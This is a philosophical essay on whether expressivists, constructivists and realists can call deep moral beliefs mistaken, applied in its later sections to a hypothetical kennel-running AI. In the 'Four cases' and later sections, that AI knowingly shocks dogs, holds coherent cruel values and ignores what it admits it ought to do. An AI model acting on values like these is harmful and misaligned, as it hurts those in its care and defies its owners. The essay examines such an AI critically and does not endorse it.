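Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn's account fails for the deepest moral errors. He calls a belief stable if no change the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, notes that this definition leaves open when the believer has to endorse the changes. If she only has to endorse them at the end, brainwashing could make a belief unstable if it left her pleased with the result. If she has to endorse them all now, we ignore the possibility that her standards will improve. Ridge therefore calls a belief stable if it would survive every series of changes in which she would endorse each change as it happened. She has no rational way to give up a belief that is stable in this sense.

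Egan's argument runs as follows:

1. Other people can have moral beliefs that are stable but mistaken.
2. On Blackburn's account, to think that a belief of mine may be mistaken is to think that some improvement might lead me to abandon it.
3. To think that my belief is stable is to think that no improvement would.
4. So I can't coherently think that a belief of mine is stable but may be mistaken.
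5. I therefore have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make, and I have it without knowing anything in particular about myself.
6. But it is smug to think that I have a guarantee of this kind that others lack.

Suppose Ben's neighbour Tom also believes there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Tom admires toughness and regards sympathy for animals as a weakness he has outgrown. A day in a slaughterhouse would not move him, and he wouldn't count any change that softened him as an improvement, so his belief is stable. Ben can still think Tom may be mistaken, because Ben himself might give up the belief after such a visit and would regard that change as an improvement.

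Now suppose that Ben's belief is stable too, because he would go on eating meat after every change he endorsed. To think that he may still be mistaken, he would have to think that some improvement might change his mind, but he has ruled that out by accepting that his belief is stable. Ben and Tom believe the same thing, so if one of them is wrong, both are. Yet Ben can think that the belief is both stable and possibly false only when he thinks of it as Tom's.

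Bex-Priestley adds that the last step is an evaluative claim, roughly that nobody should assume their own position is better than other people's. Expressivists don't have to agree with it, but Blackburn's programme fails if they can't make sense of it, since ordinary moralists apparently can.

### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a belief is true if nothing Ben could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a belief is true if no improvement would undermine it, whether or not Ben could recognise it as one. Blackburn rejects the first claim and accepts the second. Egan defined stability by what the believer would recognise, so Ben's belief about meat could be stable but false, because an improvement he would never recognise as one might undermine it.

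If this is right, quasi-realists can admit that their own deepest values might be mistaken. Street's conclusion is then intelligible to them, and they have to answer it in some other way, as Blackburn does by defending his values one at a time.

Ridge agrees that Egan slipped from one claim to the other. But he and Sebastian Köhler, who had criticised Blackburn's reply earlier, both think the reply leaves the main problem unsolved. Expressivists have to explain what state of mind a person is in when she says, "My belief is stable, but I may be mistaken." In their view, calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it. Ben would apparently have to approve of a change while thinking he could never approve of it.

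He can do something close to this if his approval varies over time. Suppose he thinks he would improve by working on a farm for a year and then reading what philosophers say about animals, but fears that the year would harden him and he would no longer see any point in the reading. His belief about meat might then survive every change he would approve of at the time, but not the whole course he approves of now. So he can coherently think that his belief is stable and may be mistaken. But he is only worrying about becoming obstinate, and he identifies the error by his present standards. Street is asking about errors that none of his standards would reveal, now or later.

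### Ridge on "would" and "could"

Ridge tries to supply the missing state of mind. In his example, he is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen it would fall. He also admits that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he hasn't completely ruled out that a fairy would keep it in the air. These thoughts are consistent because the first concerns what would happen in situations much like the actual one, whereas the second concerns every possibility he has not ruled out with certainty.

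He treats moral doubt in the same way. He believes that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and he thinks this belief is stable. He is confident that a moral saint whose opinion he trusted would not contradict him, but he can't give the possibility of being contradicted a probability of zero. Some evidence or argument he can't imagine might, by his own standards, permit him to give up the belief. So he can say both that the belief would survive every improvement and that it might be mistaken.

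A critic can strengthen Egan's argument by considering a belief that no *possible* improvement could undermine, which Ridge calls hyper-stable. Ridge concedes that nobody can coherently think that one of her own beliefs is hyper-stable and might be mistaken. But he thinks only a dogmatic person would be certain that any of her substantive moral beliefs was hyper-stable. Intelligent philosophers argue that nothing is really good, and some Stoic or ascetic views deny that pleasure is good. Ridge thinks it would be arrogant to give such views no chance of being right. So if expressivists who are certain that they could never change their minds seem smug, the smugness comes from that certainty rather than from their expressivism.

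His reply depends on expressivists being able to explain degrees of moral confidence, which he admits is a large assumption. Michael Smith had argued that expressivists can't distinguish how sure a person is that lying is wrong from how important she thinks it is, or from how easily she would change her mind.

Even if the assumption holds, Ridge gives quasi-realists less than they seem to need. He lets Ben say, "My belief is stable, but I might be mistaken." But Ben is then considering the chance that an improvement would change his mind after all, which would mean the belief was not beyond correction. Street asks him to suppose that the belief *is* beyond correction and is false. Ridge's account does not supply that thought, so it doesn't make Street's argument available again.

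### Bex-Priestley's acceptance of the asymmetry

Bex-Priestley presses a similar point against Ridge. Ben doesn't have to be certain that any of his beliefs is stable. He only has to allow that one of them may be stable without his knowing it, and ask what would follow. According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist can't coherently suppose that such a belief would be false, and must therefore accept this conditional:

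*Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.*

Realists reject it. Clare, for instance, can suppose that she has false moral beliefs that no improvement would remove. Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism fails in the form Blackburn first proposed, because realists can make a first-order claim that expressivists cannot. He thinks expressivists should welcome this result.

Quasi-realists could avoid the asymmetry between themselves and others by denying that anyone can be stably mistaken. They might hope that everybody who kept improving would reach the same conclusions, or say that people who settle on different conclusions are each right in their own terms. Bex-Priestley rejects both options because he thinks an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, and he can't bring himself to say that Caligula would be right to torture innocent people. He prefers to say that Caligula,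 unlike himself, is cut off from the moral truth.

This is less arrogant than it sounds, because he admits that any of his moral beliefs, even the most basic, might be false. He denies only that they could be both false and beyond correction. He also believes that everyone he has met can reach the moral truth as well as he can, though he has had to learn this from experience. The guarantee doesn't even cover his own past and future selves, whom he has to examine as he would anyone else.

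Ridge considered a related objection, that an expressivist must admit that he would be right if one of his beliefs *became* hyper-stable. He answered that he would judge this more dogmatic version of himself by the standards he has now, and would think him overconfident. This answer works for an imagined self, but not for the possibility that Ben, as he is, already has a stable belief that is false. So Ben can say that if he had evolved to love cruelty he would have been wrong, and that no amount of reflection would have corrected him, but he cannot think that he may be in that position now.

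Bex-Priestley thinks this protects expressivists from radical scepticism. A realist who says that Caligula's moral faculties are faulty has to explain how she knows that hers are not. Expressivists also believe that they have access to the truth, but Bex-Priestley says that "we think it because we must." If he is right, a quasi-realist can't coherently conclude that she is hopeless at recognising moral truth.

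Street could reply that this concedes much of what she wanted. Her constructivism also implies that Ben's judgements about his own reasons are true if they withstand scrutiny from his standpoint. Ben now accepts something very similar about himself, and disagrees with her mainly about Caligula and Ann. He has also given up the thought that, for all he knows, he would reject the moral truth however much he improved.

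Ben can answer that a guarantee against error does not make the truth depend on him. Nobody can coherently think that she is mistaken in believing that she exists, but her existence doesn't depend on her believing it. Similarly, Bex-Priestley denies that torture is wrong because of anything about him or his sensibility. This is a good answer about dependence. But we can see why the guarantee holds for existence, since a person has to exist to believe anything. Ben's guarantee comes from the expressivist account of what he means by "I may be mistaken", and that account gives us no reason to think that his standards are better than Ann's. Ann has the same guarantee about herself, and Ben has to say that she can't coherently reject it even though it is false of her.

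### Whether the account of doubt is too narrow

Another response is that the account of doubt is at fault. Gamester observes that the idea of a stable but mistaken judgement seems coherent, whether or not it is plausible, so expressivists should be able to make sense of it. He also argues that neither side has worked out the idea of improvement in enough detail to settle the dispute.

He starts with moral outlooks, which include views about what makes one outlook better than another. An outlook is *accessible* from Ben's if he could reach it through a series of changes, each of them an improvement by the lights of the outlook he had just before it. Then

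*x* is a stable point for *p* if *x* includes the judgement that *p*, and so does every outlook accessible from *x*.

An outlook can also be a stable point for the absence of the judgement, if neither it nor any outlook accessible from it includes *p*. In a third case, the person never settles, because whatever she thinks about *p*, a further improvement would change her mind and another would change it back.

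Gamester uses these definitions to build a theory of when moral judgements are correct, and argues that it leaves enough room for a person to be fallible. To answer the charge of smugness, he says that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the deepest level, it may be indeterminate which is correct. Ben then doesn't have to claim that he is immune to an error the other person has made. But this makes Ann's case harder. If her outlook counts as reasonable, Ben can no longer say that she is simply wrong about kicking dogs, and there is no determinate truth for evolution to have led either of them away from. If he says that her outlook is unreasonable, he can call her mistaken, but the asymmetry between them returns.

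Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice that people show in moral conversation. A quasi-realist can offer others as much humility as he expects from them, so Lenman sees no objectionable asymmetry. This is a reasonable defence of the quasi-realist's character, but it doesn't help us assess Street's argument, because Ben could listen to everyone with humility and still be unable to think that his own outlook was mistaken beyond correction.

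Expressivists who want to allow fully for fundamental error could stop explaining doubt in terms of improvement and say that "I might be mistaken" simply expresses less than complete confidence. Ben might be 99 per cent confident that cruelty is wrong and spread the remaining 1 per cent over various possibilities, including one in which cruelty is fine and he would never come to see it. He could then consider exactly the kind of error Street has in mind. This approach also needs an expressivist theory of moral confidence, and it is more demanding than Ridge's because Ben must have some confidence in a moral claim that none of his standards would ever support. If it succeeds, Ben could at least believe Street's conclusion.

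### Conceiving of an error and having evidence of one

Even if Ben can conceive of his deepest values being mistaken, he would still need a reason to believe that they are. A man can conceive of having a disease that causes no symptoms and that no test could detect, but this gives him no reason to think he is ill. Clare, a realist, has always been able to conceive of being fundamentally wrong about morality, and she has not concluded that she probably is.

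People often have evidence of moral errors they can correct. Ben may notice that he gets angry whenever somebody mentions slaughterhouses, or that his views about meat are very convenient for him. This evidence can lead him to change his mind, and he would regard the change as an improvement. He could not find evidence of a fundamental error in this way, because such an error would survive every change he endorsed. Any evidence of a fundamental error would have to be indirect, such as evidence about where his values came from.

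Street thinks that evolution provides such evidence. In her view, Ben is like a man who learns that he grew up next to a factory that leaked poison. But the man has reason to worry because doctors have found that people exposed to the poison often fall ill, whereas nobody has compared evolved values with the independent moral truth and found that they usually differ from it. As in the lottery comparison, Street still has to persuade Ben that he should have started out thinking he was unlikely to be right, and he can refuse even if he finds her conclusion intelligible.

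## Which views can call an AI's values mistaken

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He also thought these people would have a conscience, so a woman who had let her brother live might feel guilty.

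Ben and Clare will both say that these women are wrong to kill their brothers. Street's answer would depend on the women's other values. If they also think it wrong to kill anyone who has done no harm, one of their own values counts against the killing. If none of their values counts against it, Street will say that they have no reason to stop.

Street's ideally coherent Caligula, a character borrowed from Gibbard, wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, none of his values conflict, and he has overlooked nothing that follows from them, so nobody could tell him anything that would change his mind. The real emperor can't have been like this. He presumably wanted people to admire him and was fond of a few of them, so an adviser could have told him that his cruelty was damaging things he cared about.

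Street's grass-counter can be as coherent as Caligula, but he is harmless, which makes him useful for testing our intuitions. If our horror at Caligula is the only thing that leads us to say he has a reason to stop, we should feel no need to say the same about a man counting blades of grass. Yet many people think the grass-counter is missing something, and they don't just mean that they would hate to live as he does. Street has to explain this reaction as well as our horror at Caligula.

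Philosophical Disquisitions' *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises Street's reply to the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin, who held that only realists can support our conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. Street answers that Caligula's reason to torture gives us no reason to join in, so we may still condemn him and would be within our rights to stop him. She adds that hardly any human being could be as coherent as he is, and that his reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full detail.

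The point about human beings is less comforting when applied to an AI. People pick up their values piecemeal, from parents, friends and enemies, and seldom make them consistent. An AI's values might be much more consistent than any person's. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the thesis is true, greater intelligence would not by itself improve an AI's values.

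Kantian constructivists deny that a coherent Caligula is possible. As Guardo explains, Christine Korsgaard thinks that reasons depend on an agent's standpoint but that certain moral judgements are true from every standpoint. If she is right, any AI that acts for reasons is committed to those judgements, and a cruel one is mistaken by its own standards. But this would not make cruel machines less dangerous, because a system could do the same damage without seeing what its standpoint commits it to, or without being an agent in Korsgaard's sense. Street and most of the quasi-realists and realists who argue with her about Caligula reject Korsgaard's view.

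### Four cases

Suppose a company trains an AI to run boarding kennels. The AI has settled values that guide what it does, and it can defend them and test them against one another. Some people doubt that any AI could have values. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, sets a low standard: he is willing to interpret a leopard chasing an impala as judging that it would be good to catch it. A system with no evaluative attitudes would have no reasons on Street's view, and so couldn't be mistaken about them. We can suppose that this one has them and consider four versions of the story:

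- **The AI is wrong about the facts.** It cares about the dogs' comfort. It fits them with collars that give a painful shock when they bark, because it believes that they feel only a faint buzz.
- **It violates its own values.** It knows that the shocks hurt and cares more about the dogs' comfort than about quiet, but it judges that it should use the collars on noisy nights. It has never compared these judgements.
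- **It is coherent but cruel.** It values obedience for its own sake and thinks it good that disobedient dogs suffer. It knows how much the shocks hurt, and none of its other values count against using them.
- **It calls us mistaken.** The cruel AI tells the owners that they are wrong to comfort a disobedient dog, and that they would be wrong even if every human being agreed with them.

| | Humean constructivism | Quasi-realism | Robust realism |
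|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI is wrong about the facts** | Mistaken: given the facts, its own values count against the collars | Mistaken: its belief is false, and we oppose using the collars | Mistaken: its belief is false, and it ought not to use the collars |
| **It violates its own values** | Mistaken: its judgement fails scrutiny from its own standpoint | Mistaken: we oppose using the collars, whether or not it is consistent | Mistaken: using the collars is wrong, whether or not it is consistent |
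| **It is coherent but cruel** | Not mistaken about its reasons, though we may oppose it | Mistaken: we reject its values, even for the case in which we have them | Mistaken if it believes that cruelty is right |
| **It calls us mistaken** | It is wrong about our reasons, unless its criticism follows from our values | It is wrong, since we disagree with it, but it can say the same of us | At most one side is right, and realism alone does not settle which |

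Constructivists, quasi-realists and realists judge the AI by different standards. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, classes Street's constructivism as a form of agent relativism, on which the truth of a normative judgement depends on the standards of the person it is about. A constructivist therefore looks to the AI's values to find out what reasons the AI has, and to the owners' values to find out theirs. A quasi-realist judges both by her own values. A realist also relies on her own values in practice, but thinks nobody's values make a normative judgement true.

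The AI that is wrong about the facts seems to be an easy case. Everyone agrees that its belief about the collars is false. The constructivist adds that the AI has an unnoticed reason to take the collars off, like the woman who doesn't know that she needs a plane to get to Rome. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) includes allowing for this kind of error among the theory's supposed strengths, which he then disputes.

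Guardo points out that Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so what an agent has reason to believe depends on that agent's standards too. He imagines Shannon, who usually accepts whatever the evidence makes very likely but thinks she shouldn't when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. On Street's account, Shannon may have no reason to accept a depressing conclusion that the rest of us have reason to accept. An AI might similarly discount evidence that would disrupt its routine. The constructivist could still say that the AI's belief about the collars is false and that it has a reason to take them off. But the constructivist might have to deny that the AI has any reason to change the belief.

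The verdicts differ even more if we reverse the example. Suppose the cruel AI believes that stroking hurts dogs, so it strokes them whenever they disobey. By the constructivist's standard, it has a reason to stop stroking them and use the collars. Ben and Clare will say that the AI's false belief leads it to do the right thing, and they will hope it never learns that the belief is false.

Something similar can happen when an AI violates its own values. Suppose the cruel AI makes an exception for one old spaniel and never shocks it. It has no principle that would justify the exception, and it is much more deeply committed to punishing disobedience. On Street's view the deeper judgement prevails, so the AI's mistake is its kindness to the spaniel. Ben and Clare think this kindness is the one thing it has got right. They can agree with the constructivist that the AI is inconsistent, but the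 inconsistency alone doesn't determine which judgement it should give up.

When Ben calls the coherent but cruel AI mistaken, he is expressing, in Gibbard's terms, a plan not to shock the dogs even in the case where he is that AI and has its values. He isn't saying that it has miscalculated. Clare means that the AI has a false belief about an irreducible moral fact. Realists can accept that whether the AI is cruel depends on what it values. Street makes the same point about Hitler, who would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thought about it.

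The AI that calls us mistaken claims that the owners have a reason to let a disobedient dog suffer, whatever they value. The constructivist denies that anyone has reasons that don't depend on what they value, so she thinks the AI is wrong about the owners for the same reason that Ben is wrong about the AI.

Street may not be able to persuade the AI, however. Guardo points out that the Darwinian dilemma relies on normative assumptions, for example that we should prefer simple, clear and explanatory scientific hypotheses. An agent that rejected these standards could have conclusive reasons to remain a realist. This doesn't trouble Guardo much, because real-life realists accept the standards and Street only needs to convince real people. But an AI with different standards of evidence would be a real opponent that her argument could not persuade.

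### What the constructivist loses

The kennel owners lose no protection by accepting Street's view. They can still switch the AI off, retrain it or take their dogs home, and their own values give them strong reason to do so. A realist who told the AI that it was violating a moral fact would make the dogs safer only if the AI cared about moral facts.

The constructivist can also explain when it is worth arguing with an AI. If the AI is wrong about the facts, its owners can show it a dog flinching. If it is violating its own values, they can point out the conflict. In both cases they are helping it see reasons it already has. But if the AI is coherent and cruel, the owners have no such reasons to show it and can only bargain with it or change it. A quasi-realist or a realist can say this too, but it follows directly from the constructivist's account of reasons.

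A constructivist can't say that the cruel AI is getting something wrong. Thinking that it is may affect what the owners hope to achieve, even if it makes no difference to what they do. Suppose the company offers two repairs. One removes the AI's cruelty. The other leaves its values as they are and locks the collars, so that it still wants to shock the dogs but can't. If the AI's values are mistaken, the owners have some reason to prefer the repair that corrects them, even if they trust the lock. A constructivist can also prefer that repair, if she dislikes there being such a mind in the world. But on her view it gives the AI new reasons in place of the old ones, rather than helping it see what it had reason to do all along.

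Her position is most uncomfortable in the spaniel case. If the owners ask whether the AI has a reason to keep sparing the dog, she has to say that it probably does not. She can add that they have excellent reasons not to tell the AI this. Her advice is sound, but many people will find it hard to believe that an agent makes a mistake by sparing one dog out of a hundred.

Street can fairly reply that we should expect to find this hard. Guardo quotes her as tracing the similarities in people's reasons to "the existence of a shared human nature". Cruel people nearly always care about something that cruelty damages, so we are usually right when we tell them they have a reason to stop. We then say the same to an AI out of habit, though it lacks that nature. This explains why we have the intuition whether or not it is true, so it doesn't show that the intuition is false. A quasi-realist will say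 that she condemns the AI because of the dogs, not because she has mistaken it for a human being.

### Whether the quasi-realist is only taking sides

Ben and the AI each say that the other is wrong. If the AI is a quasi-realist, it can explain all its claims the way Ben explains his. It rejects Ben's values for every case, including the case in which it holds them itself. It can add that it isn't reporting its own attitudes, and that the dogs deserve to suffer because they disobeyed, not because it disapproves.

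Streumer gives a precise account of what seems to be missing. He starts from a crude theory on which "is wrong" refers to the property of being disapproved of by the user of the phrase. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, and the user is whoever makes the judgement, then Fred speaks truly when he says that lying is wrong and Susan speaks truly when she denies it, which is plainly relativism. If the user is instead whoever *assesses* the judgement, then whichever of them assesses the two judgements, that person's own is true and the other's is false. Nobody ever finds that both are true, just as nobody does on the quasi-realist's theory.

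The crude theory is a kind of reductive realism, the view that all normative properties are properties we could also describe in non-normative words. Streumer argues that reductive realists can copy the rest of the quasi-realist programme. A quasi-realist takes "It would be wrong even if we thought otherwise" to express disapproval of doing the thing in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it. A reductive realist takes the same sentence to ascribe the property of being something the assessor disapproves of in this way. People who have this attitude will accept the sentence on either theory.

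Streumer asks us to imagine two communities that are alike except that quasi-realism is true of one and the copied theory is true of the other. Their members approve of the same things and accept the same moral sentences. People in both communities say that lying is wrong because it undermines trust, not because they disapprove of it. Someone who knew she lived in one of these communities could not find out which. Streumer suggests that the difference between the theories may not matter, and that both are versions of what he calls perspectivalism.

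He explains perspectivalism with a distinction from the philosopher John MacFarlane. Let A(*j*, *c*) mean that judgement *j* is accurate as assessed from perspective *c*. Let *h* be Ben's judgement that shocking the dogs is wrong and *m* the AI's judgement that it is not. There are two ways in which the judgements might exclude each other:

- *No joint accuracy:* there is no perspective *c* such that A(*h*, *c*) and A(*m*, *c*).
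- *No joint reflexive accuracy:* it is not the case that both A(*h*, Ben's perspective) and A(*m*, the AI's perspective).

Robust realists accept both claims. They will say that quasi-realists are entitled only to the one about joint accuracy. Nobody can occupy a perspective from which Ben and the AI are both right, but each may be right as assessed from its own perspective. On this reading, the symmetry between Ben and the AI remains, but Ben's theory makes it hard for him to notice.

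A quasi-realist should ask what "accurate as assessed from the AI's perspective" means. If it means only that the AI would call its own judgement accurate, she agrees, and so does Clare, since realists accept that people who are wrong think they are right. If it means that the AI has got something right, she denies it, because she thinks that shocking the dogs is wrong. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that she secretly believes both sides are correct. She doesn't believe this, and minimalism about truth gives her no other sense in which the AI's judgement could be true.

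But the answer gives her nothing the AI lacks. She might say that reality determines which moral judgements are correct. Streumer points out that an expressivist can read this claim as expressing approval of forming attitudes in response to the facts. The AI can approve of that too, and it has responded to every fact about the collars. Streumer thinks someone who reinterpreted every realist claim this way, and accepted them all, would end up believing robust realism, not quasi-realism.

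Ben's verdict is more than a report of which side he is on in one important respect. If he said, "Human beings are against shocking dogs," the AI could agree and carry on, but it can't agree that shocking dogs is wrong without giving up its own view. Ben can also give reasons for his verdict, and they are about the dogs. He can't show that his side is better to someone who shares none of his concern for them, but it is unclear who could. A judge would need some values to care which side won, and those values would already put the judge closer to one side than to the other.

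The symmetry is more troubling when Ben considers his own values. On the account of moral doubt that Egan criticised, Ben can think that the AI's deepest values are stable and false, but he can't think this of his own. The AI can likewise think this of Ben's values but not of its own. When it calls him mistaken, he can ask whether he would agree with it if he improved, and he can change his mind if he thinks he might. If he is sure he would not, he has no further way to take the accusation seriously.

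### Whether the realist can say who is right

Clare can take it seriously, because she thinks there is a fact about whether disobedient dogs deserve to suffer, and that human beings might be wrong about this however long they reflected. She doesn't believe they are wrong, but when asked why, she talks about the dogs' pain, as Ben does. As with Street's lottery, how confident she should be depends on how confident she was to begin with, and the same is true of the AI.

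Even if the AI is better informed and more careful than Clare, she needs some reason to think that information and care help people discover irreducible moral facts before she defers to it. We would defer to it about whether a bridge is safe because information and care generally help people find out about bridges, and we can see whether the bridges fall down. Clare already finds it hard to explain how human beings came to know irreducible moral facts, and an AI's knowledge of them would be no easier to explain. So the AI's intelligence should worry her less than it would if they disagreed about engineering, unless it can point to something about dogs that she has overlooked.

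Some realists would not say that one side has to be wrong. Street refused to count rigidifying as realism, because communities that fix "good" to different properties only talk past each other. Williamson replies that talking past each other doesn't make the truth of what either community says depend on its attitudes. If the clear liquid in another planet's rivers were a compound XYZ instead of H2O, its inhabitants would be right to say "Water is XYZ," and we would be right to say "Water is H2O." We would not be disagreeing, and neither could call the other mistaken, but nobody would conclude that chemistry depends on our minds.

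Williamson calls an evaluation parochial if it concerns a property of merely local interest. In his example, a leopard judges that catching an impala would be good, and the impala judges that it would be bad. He thinks both are clearly correct, because catching the impala has both the property the leopard has in mind and the one the impala has in mind. What nourishes or injures an animal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Soldiers on opposite sides of a battle may also evaluate victory parochially, without thinking the enemy is mistaken to want to win.

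This is a good objection to Street, since parochial truths of this kind satisfy her definition of realism. But it won't help anyone who wants to call the AI mistaken. If the AI uses "good" for whatever promotes obedience, its claim that the shocks are good may be true, even though our claim that they are bad is true as well. So a realist about parochial value has no better grounds than Street for calling the AI mistaken.

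Williamson allows that morality may aim at something less parochial. He compares moral theorists, who try to discount their bias towards themselves, their nation or their species, with physicists, who looked for laws that hold everywhere. He sees nothing in evolutionary theory that limits how far moral theorists could take this. The comparison is less encouraging in a dispute with the kennel AI, because physicists could use predictions to test whether they had removed a bias, and moral theorists have no such test. The AI may regard our concern for pain as the last parochial feature of human ethics, found only in creatures with nerves, and we would have to appeal to our own values to defend it.

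### An AI that knows the moral facts

Suppose we solve all these problems, so that there are moral facts, everyone's word "ought" refers to them, and the AI knows them all. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that the question of what to do would still be open. He agrees with Williamson that Street's two communities may both be expressing mind-independent truths, and he grants that this sort of realism is easy to establish, but he thinks the real problem concerns action.

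Clarke-Doane's example is killing one person to save five. Suppose that we ought to do it, but that by the standard of another property, which he calls the twin of "ought", we twin-ought not to. Two communities might know everything about both properties and agree on the facts, yet one kills the person because it acts on what it ought to do, while the other doesn't because it acts on what it twin-ought to do. He says that, for practical purposes, they might as well disagree about whether they ought to kill the person.

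The cruel AI could be like the community that follows the twin. It accepts that it ought to take off the collars, but it also knows that it twin-ought to leave them on, and it does. Clare can no longer say that the AI has a false belief about right and wrong, but she can say that it is irrational to know what one ought to do and not do it. The AI can agree, and add that it is twin-irrational to know what one twin-ought to do and not do that.

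A realist might answer that our word "ought" refers to a more natural property than its twin does, where natural properties are those that mark the real divisions in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund to show why this doesn't help. In the example, two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one of them likes exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical element. Its word refers to a more natural property, but we wouldn't conclude that its members have better taste. If the realist says that "natural" is itself a normative word, so that we ought to follow natural properties, then "natural" will have a twin too, and the same question will arise again.

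She might also say that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do, so there is no further question. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means here. If it is a factual relation between knowledge and decision, it has a twin, and the AI can ask whether to settle or twin-settle the matter. If calling a question settled expresses a commitment to act, the questions do end, but the commitment ends them, not more knowledge. He concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. Deciding what to do ends in an intention, since nobody can both leave the collars on and take them off.

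This argument affects what Clare can mean by "mistaken", but it does not show that realism is false. Clarke-Doane stipulates that we really ought to kill the one, and Clare can say with equal confidence that the AI really ought to take off the collars. If the AI believes that cruelty is right, she can call its belief false. If it knows that cruelty is wrong and doesn't care, she can call it wicked, but not mistaken about the moral facts. This is why, in the table, a realist can call the cruel AI mistaken *if* it believes that cruelty is right.

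Ben can more easily handle the AI that admits it ought to stop. On his view, to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it. Since the AI plans to keep shocking the dogs, he will say that it doesn't accept what he accepts, whatever words it uses, and that he still disagrees with it. He therefore doesn't need a separate account of what is wrong with an AI that knows the moral facts and ignores them. However, his own judgement settles only what he is to do, including what he would do in the AI's place, and not what the AI is to do, which has made a different decision.

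Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning, and knows that she can save him and that nobody else will, can decide to go in without first establishing that helping would be good. Similarly, an owner who finds her dog yelping can take off its collar without first proving that the AI's values are false.

### An AI trained on human writing

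Unlike Darwin's bee-people, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including the words people use for cruelty and fairness and many arguments about both. If such a system came to have values, they would be less alien than the bee-people's in at least this respect. But an AI could learn how people argue about cruelty without coming to care about it, as a historian can explain a religion she doesn't believe in.

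Training also seems to meet Street's two conditions for any cause that could replace natural selection in her argument. It could influence all of an AI's values, and engineers could explain that influence without mentioning independent moral truths. So if the AI says that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, we can ask why its training would have led it to discover which things are wrong. It might answer that people wrote the texts it learned from and that people are mostly right about morality, but that assumes what Street asks Ben and Clare to show.

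For the same reason, we shouldn't be greatly reassured if an AI trained on our writing agrees with our values. Its agreement might show that they are consistent enough for another reasoner to accept, but it isn't independent evidence that they are true. If natural selection led humans away from the moral truth, an AI that learned its values from humans would probably share their mistakes.

An AI's disagreement could tell us more than its agreement. Ben, who would never kick a dog, eats meat and avoids finding out what happens in slaughterhouses. Suppose an AI that learned its values from human writing tells him that pigs feel pain much as dogs do, that he has never given a reason for treating them differently, and that he is mistaken about eating meat. Street can agree with the AI if its conclusion follows from what Ben already values. Ben can come to agree with it after visiting a slaughterhouse,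 and will then say that he was wrong. Clare can say that the AI has helped him see a moral fact. An AI with the values of the bee-people might also tell Ben that he was mistaken, but on Street's view he would have no reason to listen unless it began from something he cared about.
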